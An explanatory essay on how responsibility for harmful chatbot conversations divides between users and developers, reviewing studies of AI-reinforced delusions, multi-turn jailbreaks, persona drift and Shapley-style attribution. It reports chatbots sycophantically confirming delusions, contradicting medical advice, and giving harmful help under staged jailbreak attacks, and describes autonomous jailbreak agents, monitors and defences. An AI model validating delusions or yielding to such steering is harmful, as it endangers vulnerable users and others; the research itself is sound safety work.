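If neither side has recently written anything delusional, the baselines for an average participant imply a chance of about 7% that the chatbot's next message is delusional and about 5% that the user's is. If the user then writes one delusional message, its influence starts at 5.68 and decays to $5.68 \times e^{-1.51}$, or about 1.25, by the time the chatbot replies. This raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7% to 21%. If the chatbot writes the delusional message instead, its influence starts at 1.25 and decays to $1.25 \times e^{-0.86}$, or about 0.53, by the user's next message. This raises the user's chance from 5% to 8%.

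The next table follows each message forward, ignoring any further delusional messages it may prompt.

| Turns later | User's message on chatbot | Chatbot's message on user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is larger at first but fades faster, and the chatbot's influence on the user overtakes it after about 2.3 turns, when both are small. At the third turn, the chatbot's message still raises the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 10%, while the user's message raises the odds of one from the chatbot by about 6%. Summed over all turns after the message, the user's influence is 1.61 and the chatbot's is 0.92, so a message from the user influences the chatbot more in total than a message from the chatbot influences the user.

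### What builds up

The chatbot's average influence is higher mainly because it wrote delusional messages more often. They made up 28.6% of chatbots' messages and 15.3% of users', and their effects add up when a new one arrives before the last has faded. Multiplying each total by how often such messages came gives about 0.2 for the user's influence on the chatbot and 0.3 for the chatbot's on the user, close to the published 0.24 and 0.38. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.11 to 0.48 for the user's influence and from 0.21 to 0.48 for the chatbot's, so the order might be reversed in another group of 19 people.

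The chatbot's influence on itself is clearer. It multiplied the odds of a delusional message by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while the user's influence on the chatbot was that strong in only 3.2%. With a half-life of two and a half turns, the effect can accumulate. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. By the same arithmetic as before, a chatbot that has just written five delusional messages in a row has a 60% chance of writing a sixth, even if the user has written none. A user who has just written five in a row, with none from the chatbot, has a 34% chance of writing a sixth.

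In the neighbour example, the man's suspicions could explain why the chatbot first stopped talking about shift work and babies. The chatbot's remarks about a "pattern" could explain why it still treated the surveillance as fact ten exchanges later. The user leads if leading means having the stronger immediate effect with a single message, but if it means keeping the belief going, the chatbot does.

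The strongest pathway is not sycophancy in the usual sense. This matters for the developer because a chatbot could stop flattering its users and still stand by what it had already told them. Consistency is normally desirable in a chatbot, and other researchers are working to increase it, as Mehta and colleagues note. They recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid giving harmful replies and whether they can recover after giving one.

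But these figures do not measure the developer's share of the responsibility. When a user's message prompts a delusional reply and that reply prompts three more, the equations count only the message's direct effect on each reply as the user's influence, and count the rest as the chatbot's influence on itself. Someone who held the user responsible for everything that followed from the first message would assign the user a larger share. The estimates also mostly describe GPT-4o, and a newer model may behave differently.

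### Would the delusion have come anyway?

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the equations again. This version, in which the chatbot can echo the user's delusions but cannot influence the user, fitted the logs much worse. The standard statistic for such comparisons was 2,988. It would have been about 3 if the pathway made no difference.

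This shows that a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's next message, even after allowing for the user's own earlier ones. Economists call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that one thing causes another. Suppose that the man's suspicion grows in private. He asks why anybody would be awake at three in the morning night after night, which is not a delusional thing to write. The chatbot replies that somebody may be watching him, and he then writes that the neighbour is watching him. The chatbot's message predicts his, but his growing suspicion caused both. Similarly, leading questions that the labels miss could make the chatbot's earlier messages appear to influence its later ones. Only an experiment could rule this out, and Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to draw people into delusions.

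Another weakness is that the equations treat every one of Gemini's labels as correct. Researchers checked its labels for endorsing a delusion on 20 user messages and 20 chatbot messages. Gemini had marked 12 in each group, and a majority of the researchers confirmed eight of the user messages and nine of the chatbot messages. Gemini also read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional, which would exaggerate the chatbot's influence. The labels also do not distinguish a chatbot that argued against a delusion from one that changed the subject, so the results cannot show whether arguing would have helped.

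A rival explanation is that the delusion would have developed anyway and technology only gave it its content. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long believed that the radio or television was sending them messages. They mainly dispute that the illness is new, and describe the chatbot cases as a modern form of "familiar psychopathology". If they are right, the logs may record an illness that the chatbot agreed with but did not cause. They still think chatbots can do harm, because books and films do not answer back, and an agreeable chatbot makes it easier to collude with a delusion.

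It is rarely clear from an individual case who led whom. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis but did have several risk factors, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Live Science reports that the chatbot's replies grew more affirming over the night, until it told her, "You're at the edge of something." Pierre and colleagues say it is still unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones made worse. The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. But the delusion may have required both the woman's vulnerability and the chatbot's replies, which would make each a but-for cause. Jutla also does not want to shift the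 burden to users. In the title of a letter replying to the case report, Jutla calls "AI literacy" a deflection of responsibility.

The origin of the illness is clearer in a case that Shah and Morrin (2026) describe in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A drug had brought on the man's mania, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Health records suggest that the chatbot's role varies among patients. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports a search of the records of 215,712 patients. Raters classified 28 of them as having AI psychosis and another 28 as having psychotic ideas that merely involved AI. Carlbring and Andersson's explanation fits the second group better than the first.

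Experiments show that a chatbot can influence its user's less extreme beliefs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict with another person and to repair it. The participants were not delusional, and becoming more convinced that you are right in a quarrel is very different from psychosis. But the experiments give direct evidence, which the logs alone cannot, that a chatbot's agreement can change what a person is prepared to do.

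### Could a careful user have avoided it?

The rival explanation assumes that something was already wrong with the user. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked what would happen to a user who reasons perfectly. They simulated a user who must decide between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous, and who starts out thinking each equally likely. In every round, the user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. The user then updates her belief by the rules of probability.

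An impartial chatbot picks evidence at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a spiral as catastrophic if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations.

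Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it. Suppose the user states the false opinion. An impartial chatbot reports evidence for that opinion 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the opinion, which happens $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, of the time. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial does not discount its reports, so as long as she keeps stating the false opinion, true reports will on average make her more confident in it.

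Warning the user also helped only in part. When the simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much, spirals became much rarer. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, the user noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot. Against this wary user, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth did more damage than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues add that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two real people whose spirals the press reported, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and spiralled anyway.

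The simulation bears on whether the believer in the neighbour example should have known better. The simulated chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything. When it is always sycophantic, the first opinion she states determines what she ends up believing, and the chatbot's sycophancy turns that passing opinion into a certainty. This can happen even when the user reasons carefully, so a spiral is weak evidence that the user was careless. But the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas the man in the example could have asked his wife or knocked on the neighbour's door. The simulation also leaves out the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, which was the strongest influence in the real logs.

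### Ordinary use

We can't tell what usually happens from the logs of 19 people who came to harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and outside academics, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. About one in 1,300 had severe potential for what the researchers call reality distortion, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information.

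One group of summaries closely resembles the neighbour example. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users went from a first suspicion to elaborate stories of stalking and surveillance, while Claude treated everyday events as proof and used words such as "CONFIRMED". Across all the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought validation, received it and built on it, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Dohnány and colleagues describe the same loop, and here it appears in a sample that did not rely on people donating conversations that had ended badly.

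In a summary of the study, Anthropic says that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these replies and usually accept them, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". This conclusion follows partly from how the researchers defined their categories. Besides reality distortion, they looked for conversations in which users hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. They defined these two categories by what the user does, so it is unsurprising that nearly all the users in those conversations were actively asking. They defined reality distortion mainly by what Claude does, so every case of it includes a failure on Claude's side. Claude's disposition to oblige also came from Anthropic's training.

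Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. In a later announcement about opening its data to outside researchers, it acknowledged that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions". Even so, the summary does not hold the user solely responsible. It describes a feedback loop and says that Anthropic's safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that develops over many exchanges.

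The study also found that the potential for distortion rose with the user's vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. People whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed, and who seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations favourably, so a developer that relies on such ratings will get few complaints from the users who were most misled. The figures include people like the believer and the vulnerable user but exclude many testers, because the researchers screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

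## What do multi-turn jailbreak studies show about the model's part?

Jailbreak researchers study the malicious users whom the Anthropic study left out, or programs that imitate them. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker typically spreads a harmful aim over several messages that each look innocent. Such an attacker is very different from a man worrying about his neighbour. But nobody is harmed when one program attacks another, so researchers can repeat the same attack many times and change only the attacker or only the chatbot.

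### Changing one side at a time

Let $p(m, s)$ be the chance that model $m$ gives a harmful reply when the user writes in manner $s$, and let $s_0$ stand for a neutral or plain way of writing. Two comparisons are then possible:

$$\text{effect of steering on model } m = p(m, s) - p(m, s_0)$$

$$\text{difference in disposition between } m \text{ and } m' = p(m, s) - p(m', s)$$

The top line keeps the model and changes the messages. The bottom line keeps the messages and changes the model.

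In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four models attack nine others. In each conversation, the attacker had ten turns to get the target to answer one of 70 harmful requests. Three language models scored the replies from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

The most successful attacker, DeepSeek-R1, drew a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests. The least successful, Qwen3 235B, did so for 12.86%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to at least one attacker for 90% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 2.86% (two of 70). When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies to only 4.28% of them.

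As the attacker, Qwen3 235B mostly failed because it made clumsy mistakes. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and it sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

In a study like this, the attacker keeps the same aim and method for every model but writes each message after reading the last reply, so different models receive different messages. The comparison therefore shows how each model responds to a certain kind of user, and a model that refuses firmly at the start does well partly because its refusal changes what the attacker types next.

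### One request or many turns

In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) kept the harmful aim the same and varied how the user pursued it. They took harmful requests from two published test sets and kept those that required real help from a model, called for a usable result and involved at least three stages of work. They rewrote some requests to meet these criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turned each request into a plan of about four steps and described the user's skills and motives. A simulated user followed the plan, adapting each message to the replies so far.

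The test used 132 malicious plans. The researchers used a separate program, WildGuard, to judge the replies. The harm score is the share of conversations in which the model gave harmful help. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model each whole aim in a single request.

| Model | One request | Many turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 76.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 41.7 points |
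| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 14.4 points |

Each row shows the effect of steering on one model, and each column shows how the models differ when the user does the same thing. Swapping Llama for GPT-5-mini removes about 10 points of harm with a single request, but 72 over many turns. The contribution of steering therefore depends on the model, which is one reason it is hard to divide responsibility for a conversation into percentages. The single-request test also missed most of Qwen3-4B's weakness. The model failed that test once in 132 attempts and looked nearly as safe as GPT-5-mini.

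Part of the rise occurs because a model that writes four replies has four chances to fail. A user who asks only for the first step has also not yet revealed the aim, so some of the early help reflects missing information more than compliance with a harmful request. Guo and colleagues add that simulated users cannot capture the variety of real adversaries.

### Judging the whole conversation

By the last turn, the model has the whole transcript, so ignorance is a weaker excuse. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to use the conversation history. Before every reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation so far, then writes an innocent and a hostile interpretation of what the user wants and scores each from 1 to 10. Finally, it rates the overall risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers with caution at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

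The average success rate across seven attack methods fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The training did not include two of these methods, but their success rates also fell, from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training cut the average for another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

In attacks, the trained model found signs of manipulation in only 4% of first turns but in 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, it found almost none at any point. The model became safer without refusing more harmless requests. It complied fully with 93.3% of harmless requests that sound risky, compared with 93.0% before training. The strongest rival defence let 31.4% of attacks succeed and complied with only 53.1% of these harmless requests.

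A model apparently has to learn what a worsening conversation looks like, because having the transcript is not enough by itself. The untrained Llama had the transcript, and so did the ready-made safety filters that Guo and colleagues tried on the same model. The most effective filter still left 29.55% of the malicious conversations harmful, and with it the model refused something harmless in 55% of the benign ones. It is less clear how much of TRACE's gain comes from the longer view, because the training also gave the model a great deal of extra practice at refusing attacks.

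Guo and colleagues' remedy is a small second model that follows the conversation and, when it predicts trouble, gives the chatbot advice before the next reply, such as to ask what the user is trying to do. With this monitor in place, harm scores over many turns fell to 9.85% for Llama and 0.76% for the other two models. For Llama and Qwen, those are the same scores as for a single blunt request. Wrongful refusals rose by less than three percentage points. The monitor doesn't change the chatbot's own disposition, but the company that releases the chatbot also decides whether to add a monitor, so it makes little difference to responsibility which component prevents the harm.

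It is uncertain whether either system would have helped in the neighbour example, because both were trained on conversations in which the user was either an attacker or harmless. The believer is neither, and although his messages escalate, he isn't hiding anything.

### Ordinary opening messages

Jailbreak studies show how a model tends to behave under attack. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when nobody is attacking them. They took 322 opening messages word for word from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations and had language models write another 647 based on real ones. They released the messages in May 2026 and had tested 26 models on them by September.

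Each model wrote one reply to each message. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the replies against nine rules. For instance, a chatbot should not flatter the user, go along with questionable claims, profess emotions or offer itself as a substitute for human company. A reply that breaks one of these rules is not usually harmful in itself, and Huang and colleagues call these behaviours precursors of harm. But they are close to what went wrong early in the neighbour conversation.

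Across 3,147 checks, the violation rate ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3. The message alone rarely determined the outcome. There were 42 checks that all 26 models passed and 26 that they all failed. On the remaining 3,079, the result depended on which model the user was talking to.

Both extremes come from one developer, xAI, which released the two models 19 months apart. Both models received the same messages, so the improvement is a change in disposition. It doesn't seem to come from general ability, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score higher than Grok-4.7 on a general capability index but broke more of the rules. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason also made no difference.

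These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the test includes only checks where ChatGPT or one of three older models had broken the rule in reply to the same message. The messages therefore steer in the broad sense of making a violation more likely than neutral messages would, although nobody typed them for that purpose. Using judges from two other companies changed the rates by up to 13 points but left the ranking of the models nearly the same.

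Small differences in wording also had an effect. Huang and colleagues paraphrased 18 of the messages three times each and tried the paraphrases on six models. The verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons (21.9%). About half of the changes introduced a violation and half removed one. Some of the changes may just be randomness in the models' replies. The rest are steering that no user could foresee, because the paraphrases meant the same as the originals.

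### Longer conversations and drifting characters

Huang and colleagues also used 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. They gave 16 models the conversation up to each user message, including ChatGPT's original replies, and had them write the next reply. In this test, the user's words were identical for every model. The table lists some of the models and the share of checks each one failed.

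| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 55.6% | 67.0% |

Most models did worse in the longer conversations, partly because each check there covers several replies and one bad reply is enough to fail it. The order of the models stayed broadly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from sixth place to fourteenth. A developer that tested only first replies would have judged it much too favourably. One drawback of keeping the words identical is that each model had to continue from ChatGPT's earlier replies, which it might never have written.

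In a smaller experiment, three models continued conversations with a simulated user that knew nothing about the rules and wasn't trying to get the models to break them. When a model's first reply had kept a rule, the model broke that rule within the next three exchanges in 45.9% of cases, compared with 82.4% when the first reply had already broken it.

One possible cause is that the model's character drifts. Lu and colleagues also studied what moves a model away from its default "Assistant" character. The content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the default, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. They conclude that how close a model is to the default depends mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on how close it was before.

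That seems to attribute the drift to the user, but in the logs of delusional conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the most influence. The two results rest on different measurements, internal activity in the first and delusional statements in the second. The user's latest message also depends on the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues point out, so it can carry the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies.

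Other explanations concern the model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models drifted from their assigned role, in one case within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested reason is that the standing instructions are a fixed piece of text at the start, which has less influence as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that training leaves the assistant like a half-written fictional character, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in the text it learned from. If so, the developer is responsible for the gaps, even when a user's message determines which of them shows.

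Models differ in how soon and how far they drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports tests of 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely moved. Neither the model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how far it drifted. Lu and colleagues had found coding conversations stable, but theirs lasted at most 15 turns, while some of the *ContextEcho* measurements extend to 1,500 steps. The drift in *ContextEcho* mostly affected tone and how the model described itself, a much milder problem than urging a confrontation.

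The problem also looks fixable. In the *ContextEcho* tests, a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by limiting the models' internal activity, and this did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability. Their method does not change training, but they recommend that developers look for training methods that tie a model more firmly to its character.

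### How hard did the user have to push?

Suppose a model gives way only to long and skilful pressure. It is tempting to say that the result is then mainly the attacker's work, and several findings support this. The targets in Hagendorff and colleagues' study rarely gave harmful answers to direct requests, and a clumsy attacker got little more out of them. Persistence matters as well as skill. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five methods of attack and found that the reported success of some partly reflects how many tries the attacker gets. Limiting the attacker to ten exchanges without restarts lowered success by as much as 36 percentage points. (Requiring three judges to agree lowered it by as much as 69, so any single success rate needs careful reading.)

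*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also got past the safeguards of every system they examined, given enough time. If every model can eventually be jailbroken, a successful jailbreak is weak evidence that the developer was careless.

The amount of pressure needed to jailbreak a model is far more informative about its part. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and the costs differed more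 than a hundredfold. Its testers found no general method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000.

These differences favour the opposite view, that yielding is a disposition of the model that the developer can measure before release. They also depend largely on developers' choices. According to Davies, a model's general ability explains less than 10% of the variation in its resistance, and the gains come from engineering investment. TRACE supports this, since after that training attackers needed 3 to 122 times as much effort per success, depending on their method.

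Some evidence also comes from real users. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) tracked toxicity in one large collection of ChatGPT conversations over time. The users' messages stayed about equally toxic, but the replies became less toxic in June 2023 and remained so for most of the period. The researchers attribute this to model updates. The change was modest, at 0.22 on a scale where 1 would mean every later reply was less toxic than every earlier one.

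The evidence suggests that a model's disposition explains successful jailbreaks better than the attacker's effort does. Attackers of equal skill get very different results from different models, and developers can change those results without making the models much less useful. The attacker's effort matters more when assigning blame, because it is reasonable to expect a developer to prevent failures that take ten minutes to produce, but much less reasonable to expect it to prevent every failure that takes an expert seven hours.

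The three users in the neighbour example differ widely on that measure. The tester may know what has worked on other models, and he can start again whenever the chatbot refuses. The believer is persistent, but he has only one conversation and no method, and he isn't trying to get a harmful reply. The findings closest to his case are those on ordinary messages and drifting characters, where models failed without anyone trying to make them fail.

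A harmful reply does not prove that the user was skilful. Creo and colleagues analysed about 104,000 conversations from six collections and found that those they classed as jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal ones. Their measures, including length, vocabulary and readability, can miss cunning, and they counted any conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages were toxic, whatever the user intended. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a clever user from a bad reply. A chatbot that urges a confrontation after thirty sincere messages has resisted very little pressure, and a developer can foresee a sincere, persistent user much more easily than a new method of attack.

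## Can a conversation be divided into percentages?

Users differ in how hard they push, and models in how much they resist, so it is natural to want to divide responsibility by percentage, such as 60% for the user and 40% for the developer. Juries assign percentages of fault in many injury cases. Researchers have several ways to calculate each party's contribution to a joint result, from a yes-or-no test to a complete division into shares.

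Numbers for the neighbour example make them easier to compare. Suppose researchers can run the conversation as often as they like. The steering user sends the man's thirty messages, and the neutral user discusses the same neighbour without any suspicion. The lax model is the one the man used, and the careful model is another one the researchers picked for comparison. The table gives invented probabilities that the last reply urges a confrontation.

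| | Careful model | Lax model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 1% | 5% |
| Steering user | 10% | 60% |

### Would it have happened anyway?

The simplest method is the but-for test. To apply it, the US Supreme Court says to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights Title VII Disparate Treatment Because of Defined*, a model jury instruction for discrimination cases, repeats this advice and gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Both failures count as but-for causes, even if one mattered more.

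In a harmful conversation, both sides usually pass the test. Neutral messages would have cut the chance of the harmful reply from 60% to 5%, and the careful model would have cut it to 10%, so either change alone would probably have prevented that reply. But the test doesn't show which side contributed more. Its answer in a single case is also uncertain because replies are partly random, and even the careful model would have given the man the same advice one time in ten.

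The but-for test fails when either side would have been enough on its own. Suppose the lax model urged a confrontation on anyone who mentioned a neighbour, and the man's messages drew the same advice from every model. Changing only one side would make no difference, so neither would be a but-for cause. American law has a special rule for this. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of injury law quoted by Open Casebook, treats each act as a factual cause if it would have been one without the other.

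### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the but-for test to such cases and turn it into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter makes a difference until five others switch sides and the count stands at 6 to 5. So $k$ is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6 to 5 in the first place, $k$ would be 0 and each winning voter's degree would be 1.

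The same counting works for messages. Suppose the man voiced his suspicion in six of his thirty messages, and any one of the six would have been enough to cause the harmful reply. The reply would depend on any one of them only if the other five were removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. But if someone treats the six messages as a single cause, that cause has a degree of 1.

These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Each has a degree of 1 if the wood is so wet that it takes both to start the fire, and 1/2 if either would have been enough. The neighbour example is closer to the wet-wood case, since the harmful reply is likely only when a steering user is combined with a lax model. User and model would each get a degree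 of 1, which doesn't show how to divide 100% between them.

Other formulas are also possible. Halpern calls this one "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that halving the degree of responsibility for every change needed may sometimes fit people's intuitions better. That would reduce each voter's degree of responsibility in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the tester was 90% sure that his messages would make the chatbot give the harmful reply and the believer thought the chance was 5%, their degrees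 of blame would be 0.9 and 0.05. If a critic objects that the believer should have known better, the calculation can use the beliefs a person ought to have had, but then somebody has to decide what a chatbot user ought to know.

Ordinary judgments of cause do not add up to 100% either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's causal role on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 80.4 and the user 42.2, a total of 122.6. In a second experiment, when the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user averaged 82 and the AI 62.2. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's rating but not the AI's, so a user's score can depend on who else the story mentions.

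### Sharing out the rise

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always adds up to the total. It divides a joint result by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could be added. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the general formula, which for party $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

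Here $N$ is the set of all parties, $S$ is any group that leaves out party $i$, and $v(S)$ is the result $S$ produces. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the parties are put in random order.

Two parties can be added in only two orders. In the neighbour example, adding the user means replacing the neutral messages with the man's, and adding the model means replacing the careful model with the lax one. The chance of the harmful reply is 1% before either is added and 60% after both are, so there are 59 percentage points to divide.

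| Order | User adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| User first | 10 − 1 = 9 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Model first | 60 − 5 = 55 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 32 | 27 |

The user's share is 32 points, or 54% of the rise, and the model's is 27 points, or 46%.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets the four conditions listed in *SAVOIR* (2026): the shares add up to the total, parties that contribute the same get the same share, a party that contributes nothing gets nothing, and the shares in two separate games can be added together. It also reflects differences between parties that the degree of responsibility can miss. In a three-player example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), the third player can be responsible for a result together with either of the other two. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 for all three, even though the third player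 belongs to both pairs. If no other pair could produce the result, the Shapley value would be 2/3 for the third player and 1/6 for each of the others.

The man's messages alone add 9 points, and the lax model alone adds 4. The other 46 points arise only when the two are combined, and the Shapley value gives each side half of them. No experiment could show that this split is correct, because the four measured chances are the same however anyone divides the 46 points. Someone could argue for counting the model first, which gives all 46 points to the user, because the company had released the model before the man typed anything. A critic could reply that he was already suspicious before he opened the chat. Averaging the two orders avoids having to choose between them, but the equal weighting is a convention.

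The comparison between the two shares has another odd feature. With two parties, the formula simplifies to

$$\phi_{\text{user}} - \phi_{\text{model}} = v(\text{user}) - v(\text{model})$$

which here is 10 − 5. The user gets the larger share because the steering user draws the harmful reply from the careful model more often than the neutral user draws it from the lax one. The 60% chance in the conversation that actually took place has no effect on which share is larger. That depends entirely on two conversations that never happened.

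Chance also makes the shares hard to compare. If researchers ran each combination 100 times, the 95% margin of error on the five-point difference would be about seven points either way, so they could not tell whose share was larger. With 1,000 runs each, the margin would be a little over two points.

The shares also depend on how many parties someone counts. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, three factors are all necessary for a result, so each gets a third. If a method first groups two of them as a unit, those two get a quarter each and the remaining factor gets half. A user's share could likewise rise from a third to a half if someone counted the developer and the deployer as one party. *SAVOIR* uses a finer division and calculates a Shapley value for each utterance in a dialogue. If the man's thirty messages and the model were all necessary, there would be 31 parties with equal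 shares, and his messages would account for 97% of the result.

### Compared with what?

The researchers in the example could have chosen comparisons other than the careful model and the neutral user. The next table, whose figures are also invented, keeps the lax model, the man's messages and the 60% chance, but changes what the calculation compares them with. The strict model almost never gives the harmful reply. The typical model represents an average product on the market. The worried user mentions the lights and the glance at the window, but does not insist that they mean anything.

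| Compared with | Comparison user, comparison model | Steering user, comparison model | Comparison user, lax model | User's points | Model's points | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model, neutral user | 1% | 10% | 5% | 32 | 27 | 54% |
| Strict model, neutral user | 0% | 1% | 5% | 28 | 32 | 47% |
| Typical model, neutral user | 4% | 40% | 5% | 45.5 | 10.5 | 81% |
| Careful model, worried user | 3% | 10% | 35% | 16 | 41 | 28% |

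If most models on the market would have given way to the man, the lax model looks ordinary and he accounts for most of the rise. If the comparison is with a person who is only worried, the lax model also fails many people who never pushed it, and the model accounts for most of the rise. The user's share ranges from 28% to 81% depending on the baseline, although the man, the chatbot and the harmful reply are the same in every row.

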